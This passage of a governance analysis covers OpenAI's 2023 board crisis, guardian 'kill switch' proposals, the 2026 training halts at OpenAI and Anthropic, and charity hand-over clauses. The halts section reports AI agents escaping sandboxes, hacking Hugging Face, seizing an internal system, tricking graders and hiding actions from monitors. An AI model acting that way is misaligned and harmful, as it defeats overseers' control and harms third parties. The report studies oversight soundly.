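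At noon on Friday 17 November the four told Altman by video call that they were removing him as chief executive and director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion, learned of the dismissal minutes before the announcement. It said publicly that its partnership with OpenAI would continue.

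By Saturday Microsoft and other investors were pressing the board to reinstate Altman, and senior managers were negotiating for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That was a defensible account of a nonprofit director's duty, but it is unlikely to have reassured employees who did not know what Altman was supposed to have done.

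On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. The four directors told employees that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Within hours, Microsoft announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues from OpenAI would join it to lead a new AI research team.

By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

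Negotiations continued on Tuesday, and on Wednesday 22 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. D'Angelo stayed on the board and two new directors joined, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

### What the directors knew

The board disclosed almost no evidence during those five days. The press later reported examples. The directors had not known about the launch of ChatGPT until after it happened, and Altman had clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. In October 2025, before Elon Musk's lawsuit came to trial, Sutskever testified under oath that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the outside directors. He also described talks during the crisis about merging OpenAI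 with Anthropic, which came to nothing. The merger would have handed off the entire company on terms negotiated in a weekend, with none agreed in advance.

According to Gioino, former directors testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them. Their testimony adds weight to the reason the board gave in 2023, but it came two and a half years too late to persuade the staff. The verdict against Musk did not establish whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

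How far the dismissal was about safety remains disputed. Fried and Reiter conclude from press reports that safety was apparently at least part of the motive. But OpenAI reported in March 2024 that WilmerHale, the law firm its new board had hired to review the dismissal, blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that the directors had acted without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how the firm reached these conclusions. The two explanations also overlap, because a board that gets unreliable information from its chief executive cannot oversee safety properly.

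### Legal power and bargaining power

| | Ben & Jerry's board, 2021–22 | OpenAI's board, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Power on paper | Could block certain uses of the brand | Could dismiss the chief executive and direct the whole company |
| Evidence disclosed | A statement that the sales conflicted with the company's values | A statement that Altman had not been candid, without examples |
| Notice given | A resolution a year earlier, then 17 months' notice to the licensee | None to Altman and a few minutes to Microsoft |
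| Allies secured | The company's founders, who had no vote | An interim chief executive, who changed sides within three days |
| Other side's means of retaliation | Unilever owned the business, chose its managers and controlled its money | Employees could leave, and Microsoft was willing to hire them |
| Time until reversal | 11 months | 5 days |

OpenAI's board had more legal power but lost much faster. Unilever could not take the Ben & Jerry's brand elsewhere without dealing with the independent directors, whereas much of OpenAI's value depended on employees who could resign immediately. Many also held equity and stood to lose money if the company collapsed.

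The long notice period did not protect the Ben & Jerry's decision, and may have helped Unilever by giving it time to arrange the sale before the licence expired. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, acted in secret, so they had no organised support when the staff demanded an explanation. They might have done better to prepare a public summary of the evidence and secure commitments from a few senior managers before acting. Murati, the interim chief executive, changed sides, which suggests that the board had not established how far she would support it.

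### Whether a trigger would have helped

Neither board had a predefined trigger. OpenAI's rules could have required an outside lawyer to investigate whenever the chief executive launched a major product without telling the board, and to report to the directors and staff within 30 days. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 would then have started an inquiry a year before the crisis, when OpenAI was smaller and Microsoft had not yet made its largest investment. The lawyer would have answered a narrow factual question, and the board could have imposed a lesser penalty than dismissal.

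The same rule would have been less useful if the directors had lost confidence through many small incidents, none of which met the condition. It also could not have kept employees from resigning. Its main advantage would have been making the board gather evidence and explain itself earlier, while a compromise was still possible.

Ben & Jerry's needed an agreed decision-maker more than a trigger. Everyone knew where Zinger was selling ice cream, but the board and Unilever disagreed about who could decide to stop him. The merger agreement could have sent that question to an arbitrator, with a ruling due before either side made an announcement or sold anything. The parties would also have needed to check that stopping him was lawful, because if Fried and Reiter are right about Israeli law, the company could not have kept selling in Israel while refusing to supply the settlements.

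### The argument for removable guardians

Critics usually fear that mission guardians will give in to founders, investors and employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this risk but argue that guardians may also do too much. A company cannot easily reward guardians for serving a mission as broad as benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure their success. If investors also cannot remove the guardians, nobody can hold them accountable.

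Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when guardians harm or endanger investors and also defeat their own mission. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors tried to end certain sales, but Unilever made them permanent. At OpenAI, the directors dismissed a chief executive they distrusted, but he returned and most of them lost their seats. Murati and Sutskever later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result.

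Their remedy is a "kill switch", their name for the stockholders' failsafe in Anthropic's 2023 design. They expect trustees to moderate their demands if they know that investors could remove them. Fried told Gioino that guardians could still "push things in a certain direction" but not go too far. He also acknowledged that nobody has tested the arrangement under pressure.

They concede that a kill switch also makes guardians less able to pursue the mission. They think stockholders would be unlikely to use it if humanity were really at risk, partly because they would fear public criticism or government intervention. But the evidence of such a risk may be uncertain, and stockholders would bear only part of the harm if they were wrong.

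Suppose that delaying a model would cost investors $20 billion, while releasing it carries a 5% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, of which investors would bear $50 billion. The expected harm to everyone is $50 billion, so the delay is worthwhile. But the investors' own expected loss from the release is only $2.5 billion, so they would do better financially by removing a guardian who insisted on the delay. A guardian who foresaw this might give in without a vote. Investors would then have overruled the guardian in the kind of case the arrangement was meant for, and outsiders might never find out.

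The argument also depends on investors holding the switch, and since Anthropic's flotation its founders and employees appear to hold it instead.

### Three companies

Fried and Reiter count only three companies in which guardians could override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit. They exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the charitable bodies that control them depend on the companies' profits. They also exclude Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla, which have no such outside investors. These exclusions are reasonable, but three cases are too few to estimate how often guardians fail.

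Two of the three companies had a public crisis, but by 2026 the three arrangements had operated for a combined 35 years or so, including two decades at Ben & Jerry's without an open dispute. The two companies without a kill switch accounted for both crises and about 32 of those years, or roughly one crisis every 16 years. At that rate, a company would have an 82% chance of getting through three years without a crisis even if a kill switch made no difference. Anthropic's first three years under its Trust are therefore almost no evidence that the switch works.

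Crises are also much more visible than successes. If a guardian persuades executives to abandon a dangerous plan, there may be no lawsuit or resignation for researchers to study. The public learned about the Waterbury factory from a court filing, and learned from Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had requested delays.

These two cases show that employees can defeat a board with full legal control, and that an owner can sell an asset over the objections of directors who claim a right to block the sale. They don't show what would have happened if the boards had done nothing. Safety researchers might have left OpenAI anyway, and Ben & Jerry's might have renewed Zinger's licence for another decade. The investors' losses are uncertain too, because Unilever's shares fell for several reasons, and OpenAI's investors came close to disaster but later saw the company's value rise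 enormously.

### The case for insulated guardians

Someone who favours strong guardians could conclude from the two reversals, unlike Fried and Reiter, that the boards failed to achieve their aims because other people still had ways to overpower them. Fried and Reiter call both boards "fully insulated" because investors could not vote the guardians out, but Unilever controlled the Ben and Jerry's business and OpenAI's employees could leave for Microsoft. Making guardians easier to remove would give others one more way to overpower them.

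Van den Hoek provides the best evidence for insulation. She compares several ways of protecting a social mission and finds that control over board seats was "surprisingly resilient" at Ben & Jerry's, and far more effective than contractual promises. The independent directors kept campaigning for more than twenty years under an owner that could have saved money and trouble by silencing them. The founders say that, according to internal figures, the brand's sales grew faster than Unilever's wider ice cream business in three of five recent years, so its independence did not obviously hurt sales.

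Magnum's term limit emptied the independent seats after she wrote, which weakens her conclusion. But 25 years is still a long time for such a board to last, and the former directors may yet win in court. An AI company could copy the self-renewing board and also require the guardians' consent for any change to term limits, eligibility or their code of conduct.

Insulation may also help in uneventful years. Executives have a reason to consult a guardian who can block them and whom they cannot remove, and they may drop a bad plan before it comes to a vote. Fried and Reiter write that they do not know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good for society, and they don't claim to have refuted this argument.

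By May 2024, two of OpenAI's former directors, Toner and McCauley, had concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure for profit. They argued in *The Economist* that governments needed to regulate AI. A regulator could at least apply the same rule to OpenAI and Microsoft, so that employees could not escape a safety decision by moving from one to the other.

Until such rules exist, a company could compromise by letting a supermajority remove guardians, but only after a six-month delay. If the guardians had put a model on hold, their removal would not take effect until outside experts had reviewed the evidence. Investors could still end a dispute like the one at Ben & Jerry's, which lasted more than four years, but they could not remove a guardian at short notice to get a model released.

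## The halts of 2026: what set them off and who decided

In 2023 OpenAI's directors tried to change the company's course by dismissing its chief executive. In 2026, by contrast, managers at OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly halted some of their companies' work. Most of these halts followed incidents that no published trigger covered. The clearest exception is OpenAI's slowdown of its Astra model in August, which was triggered by a threshold in its Preparedness Framework.

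Nearly all the evidence comes from the two companies. In their published accounts, neither company names the person who decided on any of these halts or reports that a board or outside body ordered one.

| Halt and its cause | What stopped | What continued | How long | Condition for restarting | Published trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before July: a model got round restrictions during internal use | Employees' access to the model | Not stated | Not stated; access returned several weeks before 20 July | New monitoring that missed only minor failures in a replay | No |
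| OpenAI, 19–20 July: agents under test had broken into Hugging Face | The cyber test, the research model mainly responsible, and runs with a possible route to the internet | Customer products | Varied by task | Stricter isolation, checked task by task | No |
| OpenAI, July–August: the same break-in | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Some other research and training | Two weeks; exact dates unpublished | Stronger security and wider monitoring | No |
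| OpenAI, 6–7 August: Astra might be Critical | Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Astra work that met them | Varied by task | Meeting the controls | Yes |
| OpenAI, by 18 August: the break-in and Astra's abilities | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Smaller runs | Until 28 August; start unpublished | New safety and security requirements in place | In part |
| OpenAI, 20 September: a research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Tests of containment | 11 days, to 1 October | Repair of the flaws those tests found | No |
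| OpenAI, late September: GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | A public release planned for October | Not stated | OpenAI still cited it as held back on 18 November | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards | No |
| Anthropic, late July: Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests | External cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones | Not stated | Over by 31 August | New monitoring, and safety practices for outside testers | No |
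| Anthropic, the same incidents | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Other training | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | New monitoring or a manual review | No |
| Anthropic, reported by December: no incident, by its account | Early training of new advanced models | Not stated | Six weeks | Not stated | No |

The triggers in both companies' policies mostly concern what a model can do. Most of the trouble in 2026 came from how models used abilities the companies already knew about, for example when models ignored limits on where they could go. A model could therefore cause a serious incident without reaching any threshold at which its developer had promised to stop.

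### Stopping after an incident

OpenAI first halted a new model after watching employees use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model could work alone for very long periods and kept looking for ways round its restrictions. Existing tests had not picked this up. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier failures to test the monitor, and restored limited access because it judged the ones the monitor missed to be minor.

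A pause like this causes little disruption, and OpenAI could make it early because only a few people were using the model. But OpenAI set the condition for restarting after the pause had begun. The new monitor can also pause a session, but the employee whose work it interrupted decides whether the alarm was false. This gives the override to the person with the most reason to use it.

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. On the same day its security staff traced a much worse incident to agents in a cyber test where it had not been running such monitoring. The agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a summary published alongside it, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), show that the company had several chances to stop sooner:

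- In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages without permission, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff linked it to a cyber test and advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and shut that system down. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
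- From 11 to 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.
- On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. It established the connection with Hugging Face the next day.

The on-call staff in June had to decide whether an unfamiliar kind of behaviour justified stopping the run, which would otherwise continue. The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of what the internal team had seen in May, so nobody connected the two. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the break-in, since it happened during later runs. But a rule that sent every such alarm to a more senior group would have given OpenAI a good chance of understanding the problem before it restarted the tests.

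OpenAI writes in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary that they "should have".

OpenAI has since promised rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A trigger clause would normally cover all three. The company's 30-minute rule for security alarms makes pausing the default, which reverses what happened in June. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because the company had already used the incident to improve its monitors when it made it.

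Carrying out OpenAI's halt took longer than deciding on it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the service its models used for training. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the family of research models had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still running. A company can't carry out a halt reliably without a list of everything that has to stop. OpenAI is now building tools to find and end tests across the company.

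### The two-week pause and the large run

In the pause that attracted the most attention, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company stressed in a newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, that it had not paused all research, all training or any customer products.

OpenAI later presented the pause as an application of its commitment to slow or stop whenever going ahead would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". That commitment is real, but it has no test, deadline or named decision-maker, so a pause of two days or two months would have fit it equally well. The pause presumably lasted two weeks because the engineering took that long.

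OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. On 18 August it wrote that it was using smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of *alignment*, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend. The largest run was still on hold on 26 August. It restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI explained on 1 September that the new safety and security requirements were in place.

The company did not publish those requirements as a list that outsiders could check, or say what evidence of alignment had been enough. It published encouraging test results for Astra in the same announcement but did not say they were the reason for the restart. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold, which suggests that managers were judging each run separately rather than lifting the pause for all of them.

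The safeguards are also a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. A company under pressure might be more tempted to trim a permanent expense like this than to cancel a two-week pause, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

### Following Astra from suspicion to release

On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls had to stop, and monitoring became compulsory wherever the model acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. A White House official told Axios that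 OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

OpenAI acted on a suspicion, without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous. Anyone who wanted to carry on as before therefore had to show that their work was secure enough, which is how a cautious trigger should work.

The formal finding came on 1 September. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In expert-led assessments, it had also found and exploited unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected. One of the framework's two definitions of Critical refers to "many" such systems, so OpenAI does not seem to have required complete proof at this stage either.

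Release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. At first, OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It also warned other customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But the large run for future versions of Astra restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. In the same announcement, on 1 September, OpenAI declared that the model's safeguards were good enough for release, and the finding itself did not halt any work.

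OpenAI could argue that it had done the necessary work early, in the weeks when it only suspected the model was Critical, and that a further halt was unnecessary. On that view, it fulfilled the purpose of the clause sooner than it had to. On a stricter reading, the framework required a halt to development, but some training of Astra continued throughout August. Both readings are possible because OpenAI had never defined a Critical standard in advance.

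The announcement partly fills that gap. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards had to prevent attackers from using Astra against well-protected systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took by itself. It gave no pass mark for either. Its results were much better than those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work | 59% | 91.5% |
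| Tried to attack surrounding systems in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident | 56% of tests | None |

These are large improvements, but about one trick request in twelve still got past Astra itself, and other safeguards have to catch those. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether that is good enough. OpenAI said in August that it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra, but it did not report their conclusions in the September announcement.

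Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for reliably staying within scope, so a good result for one version is evidently weak evidence about the next.

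On 18 November OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Withholding a finished product is probably more costly than pausing training for two weeks, and no capability threshold required it. This is the best evidence from 2026 that OpenAI's managers will sometimes stop without being required to, but they might not do so again, for example if a rival's launch were a week away.

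### Anthropic's halted tests and training

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run by a third party. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests.

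According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and, for a short time, internal ones too. For several weeks it also paused higher-risk *training environments*, the simulated tasks on which models practise.

As conditions for resuming the tests, Anthropic asked outside testers to check before each test that the model could not reach the internet, to make sure that the task was possible, and to monitor the model continuously so that they could end the test if it strayed. By 31 August, both kinds of cyber test and most of the training were running again. Some high-risk environments were waiting for a manual review, and others for better monitoring software.

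Anthropic does not cite a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason for these halts, and it mentions no decision by its board or its Trust. Its commitment to delay depends on how capable a model is and how careful rivals are, so incidents like these would not trigger it by themselves. Anthropic later conceded that its pre-release tests "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

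Managers at Anthropic had already stopped work without a public incident. In February they discarded three days of a model's training after noticing that the model was learning to trick its graders. In April they froze all changes to the training environments for about a month because staff were producing new environments faster than anyone could check them. More than 10% of the environments turned out to have problems, and Anthropic reinstated these only after repairing them.

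Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed an automated warning as a false alarm and left a faulty environment in use. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff also wrongly dismissed a problem that software had detected. These cases support a rule that work stops after an alarm until someone has shown it to be false. They don't show how often work would stop unnecessarily, because neither company has published how many alarms its staff dismissed correctly.

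### The September pause and the proposal for safety cases

OpenAI's new controls had been in place for only a few weeks when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The 30-minute rule covers only the activity that sets off an alarm, so it did not require OpenAI to stop the rest of its frontier training. The company chose to do so, and that decision was much broader than the one in August.

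On 28 September, with this training still stopped, OpenAI proposed that developers should need written safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear companies already use them. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new generation of models can behave in ways that engineers did not foresee, so it would be hard to make the argument as rigorous as one about an aircraft.

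According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the evidence would cover how the developer trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Developers would also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set the levels of recognition that would block progress. They would store records of agents' actions where nobody could alter them, so that investigators could rely on them later.

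According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI would have several senior managers review the case for a training run, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the quality of the case in their performance reviews. If nobody confirmed an urgent safety alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically.

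The new procedure is considerably better than those that failed in June and July. Training stops by default until someone has made the case for continuing, and a missed alert stops a run even if everyone is asleep. Giving each reviewer a veto also helps. If each of three reviewers would independently catch a bad case 60% of the time, together they would catch about 94%. If each also rejected a good case 10% of the time, they would block about 27% of good ones, so the company would have to accept some needless delay.

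The reviewers would not be fully independent, though, because they would read the same document and work for the same chief executive. The proposal also covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside and outside the company. OpenAI's later requirement of a safety review between stages partly fills that gap. By 18 November the company listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

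### The evidence for restarting in October

Training resumed three days after OpenAI published the proposal. The Tribune's account of the restart mentions security testing, repairs and better systems for monitoring and shutdown, but not a completed safety case.

OpenAI tested the research environment by having teams of its own AI agents try to break out. They succeeded in several ways, including reaching the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. It then reported finding no way onto the internet that was both trivial for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. This is a modest standard, because an environment could meet it and still have routes that took some effort, or easy ones that the monitors could see.

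Much therefore depends on the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risks, had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

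The two groups published this on 22 October, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the company's own tests a day later. Training had already been running for three weeks, so readers could not have questioned the evidence before the restart. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

By December, no further halt at OpenAI had come to light. That month, InfoCom reported that OpenAI had described its pause in training as damaging to its competitive position, and as a choice it had to make without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Anthropic had also cited rivals when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Yet both companies stopped important work for between 11 days and six weeks, and OpenAI still released Astra less than a month after announcing that it might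 be Critical. Developers therefore seem able to keep a promise to stop for a few weeks after a serious incident, though a pause of a year might well be ruinous.

### What boards and outsiders are known to have done

A short passage on governance in OpenAI's technical report on the July incident states that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee took part in reviewing the investigation and the repairs. The report does not record that either body ordered a halt, set a condition or approved a restart. In November OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which leaves open how often this happens.

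The committee may have done more than this, since the two delays it requested earlier became public only in court. But no published rule requires it to meet after an incident, so outsiders had no date by which to expect it to act.

Outsiders mostly supplied information. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days before the alarm that led OpenAI to investigate, and its records helped confirm that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The UK AI Security Institute reported the incident that occurred during its own tests. None of these outsiders had the power to stop either company's training.

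The most detailed independent check was a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period begins on the day the cyber tests resumed, after the sightings in May and the advice on 27 June that the run could continue, and ends before OpenAI shut the tests down later in July. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of how its staff made those decisions.

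## Hand-over and closure clauses in medical funding and charities

Before handing over money, charities that pay companies to develop medicines usually negotiate stronger rights than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. If a company abandons the purpose the charity paid for, the charity may be able to recover its investment or have someone else make the product.

### How the Gates Foundation gets its money out

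The Gates Foundation buys shares in drug companies that could help to treat the diseases of poor countries. In return, the companies sign *global access commitments*, promising to work on those diseases and to make the results affordable to the people who need them. US tax law treats such a purchase as charitable only if profit is not a significant purpose, so the foundation needs a way to withdraw its investment if a company stops serving the charitable purpose. The foundation valued these investments at $572 million at the end of 2025 (Gates Foundation, 2026).

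Law Insider's *Common use of Withdrawal Right Clause in Contracts* reproduces the terms that Visterra, a US biotechnology company, accepted. Visterra commits a "Charitability Default" if it misuses the foundation's money, fails to meet related tax obligations or materially breaches its access commitments. It does not default if it fails, for scientific reasons, to develop a vaccine. Whichever party learns of a default must promptly tell the other in writing, and Visterra must then propose a remedy. If Visterra does not cure the default by a deadline, which the public version omits, it must buy back the foundation's shares or find another buyer.

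The price is the higher of what the foundation paid and the current market value. Suppose it paid $10 million for a million shares. If they have fallen to $4 each, it still gets $10 million, and if they have risen to $25, it gets $25 million. It can also claim a share of the gain if somebody buys the company for cash in the following 12 months, or if the company goes public at more than twice the buy-back valuation. Visterra therefore can't profit by dropping its commitments, buying the foundation out and selling itself a few months later.

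The refund is least reliable when a company is short of money. Visterra does not have to pay it if doing so would make the company insolvent or break its agreements with lenders. Visterra cannot pay dividends in the meantime, but young biotechnology companies rarely pay any. A refund also does not give the foundation any of the technology.

Atreca, another biotechnology company, accepted tougher terms. It had 90 days to cure a default, and a default also entitled the foundation and the organisations it supports to use Atreca's technology for their charitable aims. Vir Biotechnology's access commitments continue even after the foundation has sold its shares. But if Vir disputes a default, its cure period starts only after a ruling, so it could gain months by contesting the notice.

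Under its *Global Access Statement*, the Gates Foundation may require a humanitarian licence to the inventions it funds and to the essential technology behind them. In some grants it takes a permanent licence at the outset, without waiting for a breach. Access commitments can also continue after a company is bought. In 2021 the foundation invested $35 million in Exscientia, which uses AI to design drugs. Recursion later bought Exscientia, and Law Insider's *Global Access Commitments Agreement* shows that Recursion included the same agreement in its own filings in February 2025.

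### CEPI's licence to take over a vaccine

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a nonprofit based in Norway, funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. In February 2019 it agreed to pay CureVac, a German company, up to $34 million to develop an automated system for making mRNA vaccines, and a vaccine against Lassa fever. CEPI's *Framework Partnering Agreement* (2019) contains a "Public Health License" that covers CureVac's technology for certain epidemic diseases. CureVac granted this licence on the day the agreement took effect, but CEPI may not use it until one of several conditions holds:

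- CureVac materially fails to do the agreed work, or does not make reasonable efforts to reach its milestones on time, and fails to put this right after a written notice.
- During an outbreak, or when one threatens, CureVac declines to make a vaccine or cannot make enough of it quickly and at an appropriate cost.
- The finished vaccine costs more to make than public agencies can afford.
- Serious safety problems threaten the long-term future of the vaccine or the manufacturing system.
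- CEPI ends the agreement because CureVac has defaulted.

Because CureVac has already granted the licence, it cannot hold out for better terms when an epidemic arrives. In an outbreak, CEPI can act before CureVac has completely failed, if late or missing work gives it good-faith reason to think that CureVac will not deliver. As in the Gates contracts, missing a milestone for reasonable scientific, safety or regulatory reasons is not a breach.

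CEPI makes the first judgement by sending a notice. If CureVac objects, the two chief executives try to settle the matter. If they fail, it goes to arbitration in London, with one arbitrator if the dispute concerns an outbreak and three otherwise. The arbitrators have a deadline, but the public version omits its length and the time allowed for fixing a breach. If an outbreak occurs or threatens during the arbitration, CEPI can use the licence to respond while the arbitrators are still deciding. Unlike Vir, CureVac would therefore gain little by stalling.

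The technology would go to manufacturers chosen in advance, not to CEPI. As soon as CEPI exercises the licence, CureVac must release the materials these manufacturers need to run the system. It must also help with the manufacturing and give CEPI copies of the relevant supplier contracts. If CEPI acts while a dispute is still in arbitration, CureVac must also hand over the necessary data, confidential information and regulatory files. But CureVac can reject a manufacturer that CEPI nominates on reasonable grounds, including commercial ones. Unless the two have already agreed on a manufacturer, a disagreement over the choice could therefore use up the time saved by the quick release.

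Hand-over clauses do not always cover all the technology. CureVac kept its method for optimising genetic sequences out of the transfer, and agreed only to use it on CEPI's behalf for a limited number of diseases. It could also offer only a time-limited licence, for the Lassa vaccine alone, to technology it had licensed from another company, Acuitas. CEPI's *Annex A*, from an agreement for a chikungunya vaccine, includes later improvements in CEPI's rights but excludes anything the developer's other contracts prevent it from granting. A company could unintentionally weaken such a licence each time it bought in a new component.

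The agreement also lets CEPI pass its rights to the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust or a charity with an equivalent mission if it expects to be unable to use them. It generally bars outsiders from enforcing its terms, but makes an exception for Gates and Wellcome. This makes it harder for CEPI and CureVac to arrange a waiver that suits only themselves, because Gates or Wellcome might object.

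### The US government's march-in rights

The American government has a similar power over a much larger body of research. Since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies have been able to keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. In exchange, the agency that paid can "march in" and require the patent's owner to license it to somebody else, or grant the licence itself if the owner refuses. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives four conditions, any one of which is enough:

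- The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use, and is not expected to within a reasonable time.
- The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
- They are not reasonably meeting a public-use requirement in federal regulations.
- They have broken, or never signed, a required agreement to manufacture in the United States.

Agencies have received about a dozen petitions to march in and have refused them all. Most petitioners wanted cheaper drugs or other medical products. The longest campaign concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost an uninsured American $178,000 a year. Between 2016 and 2021 several petitioners argued that this price violated the requirement to make the invention available "on reasonable terms". The health department replied in March 2023 that the drug was widely available, and that marching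 in would be a poor way to lower its price because the proceedings would be long and the patents had limited time left.

For two of the four conditions, including failure to put an invention to use, the Act also suspends an agency's decision until the owner has exhausted its appeals, by which time an epidemic might well be over.

In December 2023 the government published draft guidance that would let an agency count an unreasonable price as a reason to march in. About 91% of the 51,762 comments supported it. All 52 comments from universities opposed it, most because companies might stop licensing university inventions. Agencies could not agree, and two years later the government had no date for finishing the guidance. It would have affected few drugs, because a drug often depends on several patents and the government can march in only on those it helped to fund. One academic study that GAO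 reviewed found that 18 of the 883 new drugs approved between 1985 and 2022 were covered only by such patents.

The government came closest to using march-in rights in August 2025, in a case that was not about drug prices. MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary told Harvard University that his department was starting to grant licences to Harvard's patents. According to Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited*, the secretary alleged that Harvard had disclosed inventions late, neglected the preference for American industry and failed to put inventions to use. WSGR, another law firm, more cautiously described the step as a review of compliance. GAO reported in February 2026 that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights.

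The administration was in a much wider dispute with Harvard at the time, so the letter also shows the risk that officials can use a broad condition to pressure an organisation they have quarrelled with over something else. An AI developer that let a government take over its technology in an emergency would face the same risk, particularly after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

| | Gates Foundation (Visterra) | CEPI (CureVac) | US march-in rights |
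|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Misuse of funds or breach of access commitments | Uncured failure to do the work, or inability to supply in an outbreak | Invention unused, or health need unmet |
| Who judges first | Either party gives notice | CEPI | The agency that funded the research |
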